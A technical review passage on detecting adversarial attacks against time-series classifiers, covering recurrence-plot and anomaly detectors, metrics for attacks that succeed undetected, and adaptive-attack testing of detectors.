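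The detection rate also depends on which network is attacked. On LargeKitchenAppliances, a dataset of electricity use, the rate for FGSM was 0.97 when the target was the fully connected network, 0.66 for the convolutional one and 0.54 for the LSTM. The clean series and ε were the same each time, but the pattern of signs in the gradient differed, and that pattern determines whether FGSM adds a jagged change or a smoother one. A detector tested on attacks against one network may therefore perform very differently when used to protect another.

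### Recurrence plots

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar turn the series into an image before looking for signs of an attack. A recurrence plot is a square grid in which the cell at row t and column u contains the difference between two points of the series:

R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|

For the alternating series above, this gives a checkerboard of zeros and twos. Lowering the fifth point by 0.3 changes 14 of the 64 cells, all in the fifth row or fifth column. A change to one point therefore leaves a thin cross in the image, while the broad pattern stays the same.

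The detector then makes two more versions of the plot with standard image operations called opening and closing. Opening replaces each value with the lowest value nearby, then replaces each result with the highest result nearby. This removes narrow bright spots but keeps wide ones. For example, with neighbourhoods of three cells, the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes all zeros, while 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 is unchanged. Closing applies the steps in the opposite order, so it fills narrow dark gaps and leaves bright spots in place. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar use opening to suppress the traces of an attack and closing to amplify them. A clean series should have few such traces, so its three plots should have similar statistics.

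To compare the plots, the detector rescales every cell by its surroundings,

R′(t, u) = [R(t, u) − μ(t, u)] / [σ(t, u) + 1]

where μ and σ are the average and the contrast in a seven-by-seven neighbourhood. It then summarises the distribution of the rescaled values with two numbers. Three plots with two numbers each give six features, which go to a one-class SVM trained only on clean series.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested this detector on all 85 datasets of the 2015 archive, using FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum, all with ε = 0.1. It ranked significantly better than the 2020 detector and random guessing, and it produced usable features on every dataset. But the published comparison consists of average ranks. A detector that is one percentage point better than another on every dataset gets the same rank as one that is thirty points better, so users can't estimate from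 the ranks how many attacks this detector will catch.

The new detector calculated its features 3.65 times as fast as the old one on average. It loses this advantage on long recordings because the size of its plot grows with the square of the recording's length. For a series of 2,709 points, the plot has about 7.3 million cells, and the new detector was slower than the old one.

The researchers also tested whether the features can distinguish an attack from ordinary noise. They added random noise of the same strength as the attacks to clean series from two datasets and plotted the features in two dimensions. The noisy series formed a group separate from both the clean and the attacked ones. This suggests that a detector trained on examples of noise could learn to tell it from an attack. A one-class SVM is trained only on clean series, so it would probably flag the noisy group as well. A hospital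 with one poor electrode could then receive a false alarm for every recording made with it.

### General anomaly detectors

A defender could also use an existing anomaly detector, which looks for unusual data of any kind. *DODEM* (2023), for example, describes a defence for industrial maintenance systems that begins with general novelty detection. Wang and colleagues tested four anomaly detectors on their attack, TSFool, and on three other attacks.

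One detector was again a one-class SVM, and another was an isolation forest, which cuts the data at random places until each item is alone. Unusual items need fewer cuts. Among the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, a random cut between the lowest and the highest separates 20 from the rest 84% of the time, while isolating 3 always takes at least two cuts. The forest repeats this many times with different features and flags items that need few cuts on average.

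The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around an item with the density around its neighbours. An ordinary item has a factor near 1, while an item 3 units from neighbours that are typically 1 unit apart has a factor of about 3. The fourth method used an LSTM. LSTM detectors typically predict each value from the preceding ones and raise an alarm when the prediction is far off.

The table gives the true-positive rate and then the F1 score, both averaged over ten UCR datasets.

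| Attack | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49% / 0.25 | 54% / 0.27 | 70% / 0.38 | 71% / 0.31 |
| HopSkipJump | 16% / 0.09 | 11% / 0.06 | 23% / 0.11 | 51% / 0.21 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 13% / 0.08 | 12% / 0.07 | 7% / 0.05 | 34% / 0.14 |
| TSFool | 10% / 0.06 | 8% / 0.05 | 13% / 0.06 | 32% / 0.12 |

TSFool was the hardest attack to detect for three of the four detectors, and Carlini–Wagner was the hardest for the local outlier factor. Perturbation size probably explains much of the gap in detection between PGD and the other attacks, since PGD's average perturbation ratio in the main experiments was about four to six times as large as theirs. Size doesn't explain every difference, though, because HopSkipJump made slightly smaller changes than TSFool, yet three of the four detectors caught it clearly more often.

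Comparing these F1 scores with Kim and colleagues' accuracies can't establish that general detectors are far worse. F1 depends on the share of attacked data in the test, and Wang and colleagues report neither that share nor the false-positive rate.

The share of attacked data must have been well below half. On a balanced test, a detector that catches 70% of attacks has a precision of at least 41%, even if it also flags every clean series. Averaging over datasets with very different results could lower this minimum to 35%, but the local outlier factor's average precision on PGD was only 28%. If a tenth of the series were attacked, for example, a detector that caught 70% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 20% would have an F1 of only 0.40, although its accuracy on a balanced test would be 0.75.

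The true-positive rates don't depend on the mix, but they are hard to interpret without false-positive rates. The one-class SVM flagged 10% of TSFool's adversarial samples, which would be a modest success if it flagged 1% of clean data but no better than chance if it flagged 10%. The two studies also used different datasets, networks and attack settings. Running both studies' SVMs on the same files, and comparing their true-positive rates at the same false-positive rate, would show whether features designed to detect attacks work better than general ones.

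### Discriminators trained on attacks

A discriminator learns its own features from clean and attacked series. Sokerin and colleagues give it the same type of architecture as the classifier it protects, so a convolutional classifier gets a convolutional discriminator.

The strength of the training attacks is a difficult choice. A discriminator that has seen only strong attacks may learn to look for obvious damage and miss weaker ones. One that starts with very weak attacks may find nothing to learn. Sokerin and colleagues therefore begin with strong attacks and gradually make them weaker:

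1. Attack the clean training series at the starting strength and train the discriminator on both versions.
2. If its accuracy is above 0.9, reduce the strength by 20%, generate new attacked series and continue the training on them.
3. Repeat the second step until the accuracy is 0.9 or lower.

Each reduction multiplies the attack's strength by 0.8. Iterated FGSM started with ten steps of 0.03 and PGD with a limit of 0.3, so both could initially change a point by up to 0.3. Sokerin and colleagues report five to eight reductions, which lower that maximum to between about 0.10 and 0.05. The final discriminator has therefore trained on changes no larger than those in most studies of the UCR archive, and often only half as large.

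The stopping rule also means that training ends once the discriminator starts to have difficulty telling attacked series from clean ones. Sokerin and colleagues report that all of their discriminators had an accuracy above 0.85 on equal numbers of clean series and series attacked with small perturbations. However, they had to relax the rules for some combinations of dataset, classifier and attack because no discriminator reached the required accuracy.

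PGD was hard to learn, and they got better results with discriminators smaller than the classifier. They also had difficulty with SimBA, a black-box attack that changes randomly chosen points and keeps the changes that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class. They suggest that its randomness leaves no consistent pattern to recognise. This is plausible, but random changes can also be conspicuous, as the recurrence plots of noisy series show, so the architecture or the small training sets may also have contributed.

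Each discriminator was trained on one kind of attack, so its accuracy applies to cases where the defender has guessed the attack correctly. A user would also need to know, for example, how well a discriminator trained on PGD detects SimBA. A supervised detector by Teraoka and Tamura (2021) also learned from attacked series. One version gave each class two labels, one for clean members and one for attacked members, so that the detector could learn what attacked members of that class look like. According to Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, it was more accurate than the 2020 detector in most cases, which is unsurprising because the 2020 detector was not trained on attacked series.

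A detector can be highly accurate when it has more information about the source of the signal. *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) describes networks that search heart recordings for edited passages shorter than a second. The data came from 54 people doing seven activities. The best networks combined convolutional layers with transformers and had an average accuracy above 98%. They learned features that stay the same for one person during rest and exercise.

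The edits were not adversarial attacks on a classifier, so the 98% may not hold for FGSM or TIA. But comparing a recording with the same patient's earlier ones could help with a weakness of general measures, which is that clean series vary. An entropy of 0.30 may be ordinary across patients but very unusual for one whose earlier recordings all had values near 0.08.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

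*ReLATE+* is one of the few recent detectors designed for time-series classifiers. It learns from clean data how strongly each frequency normally appears, and flags a series whose deviation from those levels exceeds a high percentile of the deviations in clean data. It does this with both a Fourier transform, which describes the frequencies of the whole series, and a wavelet transform, which also captures when they occur and so should help with short disturbances.

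*ReLATE+* reports results for seven attacks on six multichannel datasets, mostly recordings of human movement. After testing a whole batch of series, the system uses whichever of the two tests flagged the larger share of the batch. For every attack except DeepFool, that share was at least 90% on every dataset.

DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that moves a series across the boundary between classes, was much harder to catch on some datasets. The Fourier test flagged 54% of DeepFool series on Cricket, a dataset of umpires' hand signals, and 15.6% on NATOPS, a dataset of aircraft handling signals. It also flagged 12.2% of the clean series on NATOPS, so it hardly distinguished the two there.

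On the BasicMotions dataset, the Fourier test flagged every clean series but none of those attacked with BIM, DeepFool or three other methods. The wavelet test flagged no clean series and at least 97.5% of the attacked ones. Because the system uses the result of whichever test flags more series, it wrongly classifies the clean batch as attacked.

The system also classifies batches, which is easier than classifying single recordings. It labels a batch clean if fewer than 13% of the series are suspicious, and fully attacked if more than 87% are. The 13% limit is just above the 12.2% of clean series that the Fourier test flagged on two of the datasets. A doctor with one recording has no batch to average over. If the system flagged a single series whenever either test did, its false-positive rate on NATOPS could be as high as 22%, the sum of the two tests' rates.

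Other recent detectors come from neighbouring fields. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series and tries to rebuild it. This one compresses each series to only two numbers, so the reconstruction loses most unusual detail. The detector measures the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the series and its reconstruction. If an attack moves every point up or down by 0.1 and the autoencoder removes this change completely, the error typically grows by about 0.01. This increase is easy to detect if clean series have an error of 0.001, but not if their errors vary between 0.05 and 0.15, so irregular data cause trouble for this detector too.

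*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* uses TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, to check the sensors of a control system. When the detector flags a reading, the system can use the model's prediction instead. In simulations with one sensor under attack, using the predictions gave smaller errors in the system's estimated state than using the corrupted readings. This substitution has no obvious equivalent for a classifier, because replacing a suspicious heartbeat with a predicted one could remove the abnormality a doctor is looking for.

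*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) checks the output of the protected model. A speaker-verification system scores how well two voices match. The method cleans the recording, recalculates the score and flags the recording if the score has changed a lot. It sets the threshold on clean recordings alone to give a chosen false-positive rate, then counts how many attacks exceed it, which is better practice than reporting accuracy alone. The same check could compare a classifier's probabilities for a heartbeat before and after light filtering. Because it measures the effect on the classifier's output, it might catch small changes that hardly alter the entropy, but it could also flag genuine recordings near the boundary between two classes.

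Research on detectors for time-series classifiers seems to have moved slowly. In April 2026, *INTARG* still cited the 2020 detector as an example of the field, along with a method that examines how densely inputs lie in a network's internal representation. Abdu-Aguye (2025), in *On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification*, developed a recurrence-based detector but then turned to purification because of the limits of detection. The resulting method, FeMPure, repairs the distortion that an attack causes inside the classifier, so the system can still classify a recording that a detector would have rejected.

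## Counting attacks that succeed and escape detection

An attack on a system with a detector works only if the same series fools the classifier and passes the detector. The undetected success rate is the share of all attacked inputs that are both misclassified and not flagged.

### One count and four rates

Suppose an attacker changes 1,000 series and the classifier gets 800 of them wrong. The detector flags 720 of these 800, and 130 of the other 200.

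| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Correctly classified | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Several rates follow from this table.

| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (raw success) | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Undetected success rate | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Success among inputs that pass the detector | 80 / 150 | 53% |
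| Evasion among misclassified inputs | 80 / 800 | 10% |

The 8% and the 53% describe the same 80 series. They are 8% of all 1,000 attempts, which is how often an attempt works, and 53% of the 150 that passed detection, which is how often the classifier is wrong about an undetected attack.

The conditional rate, here 53%, is a poor score for comparing attacks or detectors because it does not reflect how many series got past the detector. If the detector also flagged the 70 harmless series, the rate would rise to 100% without any more attacks succeeding. An attack that got only two series past the detector, both misclassified, would also score 100%, but its undetected success rate would be 0.2%.

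Readers can't work out undetected success from the attack success rate and the true-positive rate either. Here the detector flags 85% of attacked series, so multiplying 80% by the remaining 15% gives 12% instead of 8%. The product is too high because the detector catches 90% of the misclassified series but only 65% of the others. If s is the attack success rate and d the share flagged, all that follows is

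max(0, s − d) ≤ undetected success rate ≤ min(s, 1 − d)

which in this case means anything from 0% to 15%.

Sometimes these limits are enough to rank two attacks. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests a black-box attack that changes few points. Against an LSTM on the UWave dataset, it raised the attack success rate from 19.3% to 27.3% and cut the detection rate from 90.9% to 6.8%. If the detection rates cover all attacked series, the new attack's undetected success rate is between 20.5% and 27.3%, and the older attack's is at most 9.1%. If they cover only successful attacks, the undetected success rates are 25.4% and 1.8%. The new attack's rate is higher in both cases, provided that both of the older figures belong to the same attack.

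### What counts as a success

*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), a study of image classifiers, had already introduced a joint count, the "Joint Success Rate", because earlier work had assessed detection separately from whether the attack worked. An ordinary ROC curve measures detection alone, so it counts the 70 harmless series in the example as missed attacks, just like the 80 harmful ones.

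*GAT* (2019) uses the same count as its error rate, because it treats any rejection of a perturbed input as proper handling. By that standard, the system in the example handles 920 of the 1,000 series properly, but it returns the correct class for only 70. An attacker who only wanted to stop a heart monitor from giving answers would therefore succeed on most of the series.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) uses a stricter definition. A system passes on an input only if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within distance ε. Rejecting the clean version counts as an error. Because this definition covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, researchers usually can't calculate whether a system passes, so they test it against the attacks they have.

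Like the attack success rate, the joint count can include errors that the classifier would have made without the attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), a study of image detectors, avoids this by counting only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. Reporting the joint count for unattacked series as well would also work and would keep all inputs in the denominator.

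### Success behind an SVM detector

Kim and colleagues measured how often FGSM, BIM and TIA attacks succeed and escape detection by an SVM trained on all three. The table shows the average over datasets.

| Network attacked | FGSM | BIM | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 6.07% | 7.16% | 41.15% |
| Convolutional | 6.17% | 16.19% | 52.86% |
| LSTM | 6.36% | 15.32% | 44.41% |

It is not obvious which rate these are. The formula in the paper is

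Def = E[f(x′) ≠ y | D(x′) = 1]

where f is the classifier and D(x′) = 1 means that the detector lets the series through. The vertical bar makes this the conditional rate, the equivalent of 53% in the example. Yet the next sentence of the paper counts an attack as successful only if it deceives both the detector and the classifier, which describes the joint event, the equivalent of 8%.

The choice could change the conclusion. If the detector let through only 10% of TIA series, a conditional rate of 52.86% would mean an undetected success rate of about 5%. FGSM's undetected success rate could be as high as 6.17% if the detector let through nearly all of its series, so TIA's lead would no longer be certain.

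The results for single datasets strongly suggest that the reported figures are joint rates. Adiac, a dataset of outlines of microscopic algae, has 391 test series. Kim and colleagues report LSTM results of 0.26%, 21.23% and 75.96% on it, which correspond to 1, 83 and 297 of those series. If the denominator were only the series that escaped detection, 0.26% would mean that at least 378 of the 391 FGSM series escaped and the classifier got just one of them wrong. That is hard to believe, because in their separate detection test an SVM distinguished FGSM series from clean ones on Adiac with an accuracy of 0.99.

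BIM's result on Coffee, which has 28 test series, was 46.43%, or 13 out of 28. No total smaller than 28 can produce that percentage. All the LSTM results correspond to whole numbers of series out of the full test set. Large test sets can match almost any percentage, but a coincidence is unlikely for the small ones. The averages are therefore almost certainly undetected success rates, and the formula is probably a mistake.

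The same arithmetic shows a problem with the results for the other two networks. The fully connected network's BIM result on ECG200 is listed as 2.40%, which is impossible with 100 test series or fewer. All three of its results listed for ECG200 fit the 4,500 test series of ECG5000 instead, as do the convolutional network's three. The results seem to be listed under the wrong dataset names. This wouldn't affect the averages, but the single-dataset results for these two networks aren't reliable.

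A similar mix-up may affect the significance test. Kim and colleagues say they ran it on the convolutional network and found no significant difference between FGSM and BIM. But the differences they list, 1.1 points between FGSM and BIM and 35.1 between FGSM and TIA, match the results for the fully connected network. On the convolutional network, BIM leads FGSM by 10 points.

The joint rate of 52.86% is an average of very different results. With the LSTM, TIA succeeded undetected on every test series in Meat (60 series), OliveOil (30) and Wine (54), but on only 1.38% of the 4,000 in TwoPatterns. BIM did better than TIA on eight of the 54 datasets listed.

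Kim and colleagues do not report the false-positive rate, which is a more serious gap. FGSM's 6% could mean that the detector recognises FGSM or that it flags most series of any kind. If the training data contained three attacked versions of each clean series, an SVM could reach 75% accuracy by flagging everything, so training may have favoured flagging often.

The results also don't show how many of the errors the attacks caused. On ECG200 with the LSTM, 14 of the 100 series were misclassified and unflagged under FGSM, 19 under BIM and 21 under TIA. An ordinary classifier might get a similar number wrong with no attack. All these results are for ε = 0.1, so they don't show whether a smaller change would get more series past the detector.

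### Efficiency, concealability and their harmonic mean

Sokerin and colleagues score misclassification and detection separately and then combine the two scores:

E = 1 − F1 of the classifier on attacked series

C = 1 − F1 of the discriminator

S = 2EC / (E + C)

E stands for efficiency, C for concealability and S for "successfulness", the harmonic mean of E and C. S stays low if either E or C is low. An attack with E = 0.9 and C = 0.1 gets an S of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

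However, S doesn't measure how many series are both misclassified and unflagged. Suppose a test has 100 attacked series, 50 from each of two classes, and the classifier misclassifies half of each class. The discriminator flags 50 of the attacked series and none of 100 clean ones. E is 0.5, C is 0.33 and S is 0.4. The undetected success rate is 0% if the 50 flagged series are the misclassified ones and 50% if they are the correctly classified ones, but S is the same in both cases.

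Efficiency also differs from the attack success rate. With two classes, researchers normally calculate F1 only for the "positive" class. On balanced data, a classifier is wrong half the time whether an attack makes it always answer "negative" or always answer "positive", but the attack's efficiency is 1 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

The experiments covered six two-class UCR datasets and four architectures (a convolutional network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a state-space model), 24 combinations in all. Sokerin and colleagues compared plain iFGSM with two versions that also use the discriminator's output, one through a weighted sum and the other through a harmonic mean. They also included SGM, a smooth attack by Pialla and colleagues. The table shows the average results.

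| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iFGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| iFGSM with harmonic regularisation | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |
| iFGSM with sum regularisation | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |

The last column averages the harmonic means of the 24 combinations, so it isn't the harmonic mean of the other two columns. For plain iFGSM, the last column is 0.300, while the harmonic mean of the other two is 0.374.

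The sum-regularised attack is somewhat less efficient but much more concealable. It scored higher than plain iFGSM in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, and it beat SGM in 18. Its advantage over plain iFGSM is much too consistent to be chance, although the size of the advantage varies a lot. On PowerCons, a dataset of household electricity use, the sum-regularised attack scored 0.970 against the transformer but only 0.379 against the recurrent network, where plain iFGSM scored 0.376.

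The Coffee dataset raises all the averages. Both regularised attacks scored a perfect 1.0 on it against all four architectures, and plain iFGSM also scored 1.0 against the convolutional network. The discriminators may have been weak because they had only 28 clean training series. Without Coffee, the mean falls from 0.786 to 0.743 for the sum-regularised attack and from 0.300 to 0.209 for plain iFGSM.

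### What a concealability of 0.878 means

A coin toss gives a concealability of about 0.5 on balanced data. A value far above that means the discriminator seldom flags attacked series, though it may still distinguish them from clean ones at least as well as chance.

A concealability of 0.878 corresponds to an F1 of 0.122. On balanced data, the true-positive rate is then between 6.5% and 13%, whatever the false-positive rate. If the discriminator also flags 7% of clean series, it does no better than chance. If it flags 15% of clean series, it flags attacked series only about half as often, and a defender might be able to spot them by their unusually low scores. Sokerin and colleagues don't report false-positive rates for these tests, so readers can't tell which case applies.

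They describe the scores as calculated on perturbed data, which could mean that the test contained no clean series. Flagging every series would then give a concealability of 0, and flagging by coin toss would give about 0.33. A concealability of 0.878 would still correspond to a true-positive rate of about 6.5%.

The same discriminator guided the regularised attacks and then scored them, so a high concealability shows only that an attack fooled the network it was optimised to fool. A different detector, or one retrained on the new attack, might perform differently.

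Sokerin and colleagues also chose their results in a way that favours high scores. For each attack, they tried several settings and reported the iteration with the highest S. To avoid picking an early iteration with changes too small to detect, they considered only iterations after the 40th for iFGSM, or those where efficiency was above 0.9. This precaution is sensible, but the reported S is still the best of many values, apparently on the same test series.

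Sum regularisation had 24 combinations of step size and weight, while harmonic regularisation had no weight to tune, so presumably it had only the four step sizes. If random variation between settings had a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 24 would typically be about 0.10 above the average and the best of four about 0.05. This bias could change which of two similar attacks scored higher, but it couldn't explain the gap between 0.300 and 0.786. The harmonic version also did just as well with fewer settings.

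Perturbation size is a bigger problem for the comparison. The paper's iFGSM formula doesn't limit the total change, and the step sizes range from 0.005 to 0.05. After 40 steps, a point could move by up to 0.2 standard deviations at the smallest step size and up to 2 at the largest. Two attacks with the same S may therefore have made changes of very different sizes, and the averages don't correspond to any single ε.

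Sokerin and colleagues describe their attack as concealed from human observers, but their paper, including the appendices, reports no test with people. The appendices show example plots, cut to the first 50 or 100 points, in which the regularised attack leaves fewer artefacts than plain iFGSM. In these examples, the discriminator's score was close to 1 for the plain attack and below 0.2 for the regularised one. These scores support the claim about the discriminator, but a person might judge the same series differently.

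Baronov and colleagues, including Sokerin and Zaytsev from the same team, later evaluated their 2026 attack without a detector. They scored it by fooling rate, 1 − F1 of the classifier, accuracy and speed. They judged stealth from plots, where the attack sometimes looked smoother than iFGSM and sometimes more conspicuous, and left discriminator-based training to future work. Their fooling rates of up to 97% therefore don't show how many series a detector would have stopped.

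### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation needs to report at least the attack success rate, the undetected success rate and the detector's false-positive rate, for a range of perturbation sizes. The attack success rate is necessary because a low undetected success rate could come from either a robust classifier or a good detector. In the example at the start of this section, the classifier fails on 80% of attacked series and the detector provides nearly all the protection, so the system would be highly vulnerable if someone found a way around the detector.

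To weigh false alarms against blocked attacks, Yun and colleagues combine performance on clean and attacked inputs in one formula:

system accuracy = (1 − p) × CA + p × RA

Here p is the share of inputs that are attacked. CA is the share of clean inputs that the system classifies correctly and doesn't flag, and RA is the share of attacked inputs that it either flags or classifies correctly.

Suppose the classifier in the example labels 90% of clean series correctly, and the detector flags 10% of clean series regardless of whether the classifier is right. The detector then lowers CA from 90% to 81% and raises RA from 20% to 92%, so system accuracy improves only if more than one input in nine is attacked. This calculation treats a false alarm as being as bad as a wrong answer, which is often too harsh, but it shows that an undetected success rate of 8% isn't enough on its own to justify using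 a detector.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) sets the detector's threshold using only clean data, so that the detector rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean examples. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* instead reports results at the threshold where the joint success rate equals the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs rejected. An attack with a 20% joint success rate is therefore measured at a 20% false-positive rate, and one with 5% at 5%. The two attacks face different thresholds, but a defender has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack will come.

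Yun and colleagues rank the detector's scores on n clean inputs and put the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the desired false-positive rate. With 100 clean series, the lowest α this rule allows is about 1%, which puts the threshold at the highest score.

An evaluation needs a range of perturbation sizes (ε) because the rate of undetected success can fall as ε grows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend plotting attack success against perturbation size until success reaches 100%, and they treat a success rate that doesn't rise with size as a sign of a faulty test. That check works for raw success, but a larger perturbation may also be easier to detect, as these invented figures illustrate.

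| ε | Raw success | Share of successes flagged | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 90% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 95% | 99% | 1% |

A study that tested only ε = 0.1 would report 8%, although the attack succeeds undetected almost four times as often at ε = 0.05. This pattern depends on the detector. Yun and colleagues tested image perturbations between 0.01 and 0.1 and found that one of their two detection scores generally improved as the perturbations grew, while the other often got worse.

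Carlini and colleagues also ask for the accuracy on clean data and, for systems that can reject inputs, a ROC curve. For time series, the most useful addition would be the raw counts. If a paper gives the four counts from the first table of this section for each ε, and the number of clean series flagged, readers can calculate every rate and judge its precision. For example, with 8 undetected successes among ECG200's 100 test series, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of undetected success is about 3.5% to 15%.

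## Testing detectors against attacks that anticipate them

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade a detector. FGSM, for example, changes the input only to raise the classifier's loss, and the irregularity that makes it detectable is a side effect. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector it will face, so it may cause the same errors without the same irregularity.

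Suppose 20 changes to a heartbeat would each make the classifier mislabel it, and the detector flags each change with a probability of 90%. A standard attack finds one of these changes without regard to the detector, so it evades the detector 10% of the time. An adaptive attack needs only one change that the detector misses, and if the flags are independent, at least one exists for 88% of such heartbeats.

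A low detection rate can be just as short-lived. The attack may exploit a weakness of only one detector, and the defender could remove that weakness by training the detector on examples of the attack.

### Four test conditions

A full evaluation would therefore test a detector in four ways:

1. Known attack: the detector has trained on examples of the attack it faces.
2. Unseen attack: the detector has trained only on clean series or on other attacks, and the attack ignores it.
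3. Aware attack: the attack is adaptive.
4. Retrained detector: the defender trains the detector again on examples of the adaptive attack and tests it on new ones.

The attacker moves last in the aware test, and the defender moves last in the retraining test. The attacker could adapt again to the retrained detector, so one round of each test may not be conclusive. The table shows what the main time-series studies cover.

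| Study | Known attack | Unseen attack | Aware attack | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdu-Aguye and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ding and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Sokerin and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing a retrained detector. They trained an SVM on all three attacks, and TIA still often succeeded without the SVM detecting it. But they give no comparable result for the same SVM trained without TIA examples, so it is unclear how much including them helped.

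Sokerin and colleagues froze their discriminators after training them only on the plain attacks. With little extra work, they could have added the concealed series to their repeated rounds of training, which would have shown whether the attacks stay concealed from discriminators trained on them.

### Re-testing ten image detectors

The case for adaptive testing comes from image research. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They considered attackers who don't know that a detector exists, those who know its design but not its parameters, and those who know everything about it.

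Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even against attackers unaware of them. One of them, a network that uses the outputs of the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, the best trained version of this detector caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images. A high detection rate on FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch stronger attacks, even those not designed to avoid it.

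Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors using full knowledge of how they worked. Five detectors made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two made it substantially harder only on simple data. Attackers often didn't need full knowledge. One defence gave the classifier an extra class for attacked digits, but an attack prepared on a separately trained copy succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence.

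Their work also shows that a detector can seem robust because the adaptive attack used to test it was poorly designed. One detector runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flags images whose predictions vary. It still caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack, but a better-designed attack fooled it 98% of the time.

Another detector worked on MNIST only because the borders of the digit images are almost always empty, and typical attacks leave faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, it found no difference between clean and attacked images. Time-series detectors could depend on similar quirks, such as the zero padding in the CERN recordings or the smoothness of the olive oil spectra, so good results on a few datasets may be due more to the data than to the detector.

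### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr gives a more general reason for doubt. He proves that a system that either rejects or correctly classifies every input changed by up to ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without rejecting any inputs.

The new classifier works in two steps. If the original system accepts the input x′, the classifier returns the same label. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of x′ for any input z that the system accepts, and returns the label of z. If x is the clean original and x′ is within ε/2 of it, then

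d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

where d is the distance. The system is robust up to ε and accepts z, so the label of z must be correct. The search can't come up empty either, because x itself is within range and the system accepts it.

The proof has three conditions. Two come from the paper's strict definition of success, which requires the system to withstand every change within ε, not just known attacks, and counts rejecting a clean input as an error. The third is that the distance must obey the triangle inequality, which the formula above relies on.

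L2 and L∞ obey this rule, but dynamic time warping doesn't. The series (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) has a warping distance of 0 from (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) and of 1 from (0, 2, 0, 0, 0), yet the last two series are 3 apart. The theorem therefore doesn't cover attacks limited by warping distance.

The construction's main caveat is computational. Searching for an accepted input near x′ is usually intractable when the system is a neural network, so the new classifier exists in theory but can't be run in practice. An efficient detector might therefore be possible even where an efficient robust classifier is not. Tramèr replies that researchers know of no way to turn extra computation into robustness, and that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation does. His construction needs no additional training data.

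He uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. From a detector's results, he estimates robust accuracy as at least

1 − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate + clean error)

and compares it with the best known classifier at half the perturbation size. For 12 of 14 image detectors, the implied classifier would have been far better than any that existed. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a size where the best classifier managed 30%. Most of the detectors had faced only fixed attacks, which probably explains the inflated figures.

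The check can be applied roughly to time series. Kim and colleagues' SVMs separated FGSM series from clean ones with an average accuracy of 0.87, so on a balanced test their two error rates add up to 0.26. Han's classifier mislabelled 17.7% of clean series. Subtracting both from 1 gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% at ε = 0.1, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at ε = 0.05. Han's best defence reached 55.9% under PGD at the larger ε = 0.1, so the SVMs' detection result isn't suspicious. But passing the check is not evidence that the SVMs would withstand an adaptive attack, and the comparison mixes different networks and datasets.

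### What later work has added

Under Tramèr's measure, rejecting a changed input is a success, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can therefore score well even if very small changes cause it to reject inputs. A model trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 75.5% on MNIST at ε = 0.4 and rejected only 1.82% of clean images. But for 99.3% of the images, some change no larger than 0.02 caused the model to reject the image. A heart monitor with this flaw might stop giving answers whenever an electrode was slightly loose.

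They propose counting rejection as an error for changes up to a chosen fraction α of ε. Plotting robust accuracy against α from 0 to 1 gives a curve that starts at Tramèr's measure and ends at ordinary robust accuracy, where every rejection counts as an error. A user can then choose α based on how much harm a rejection would do.

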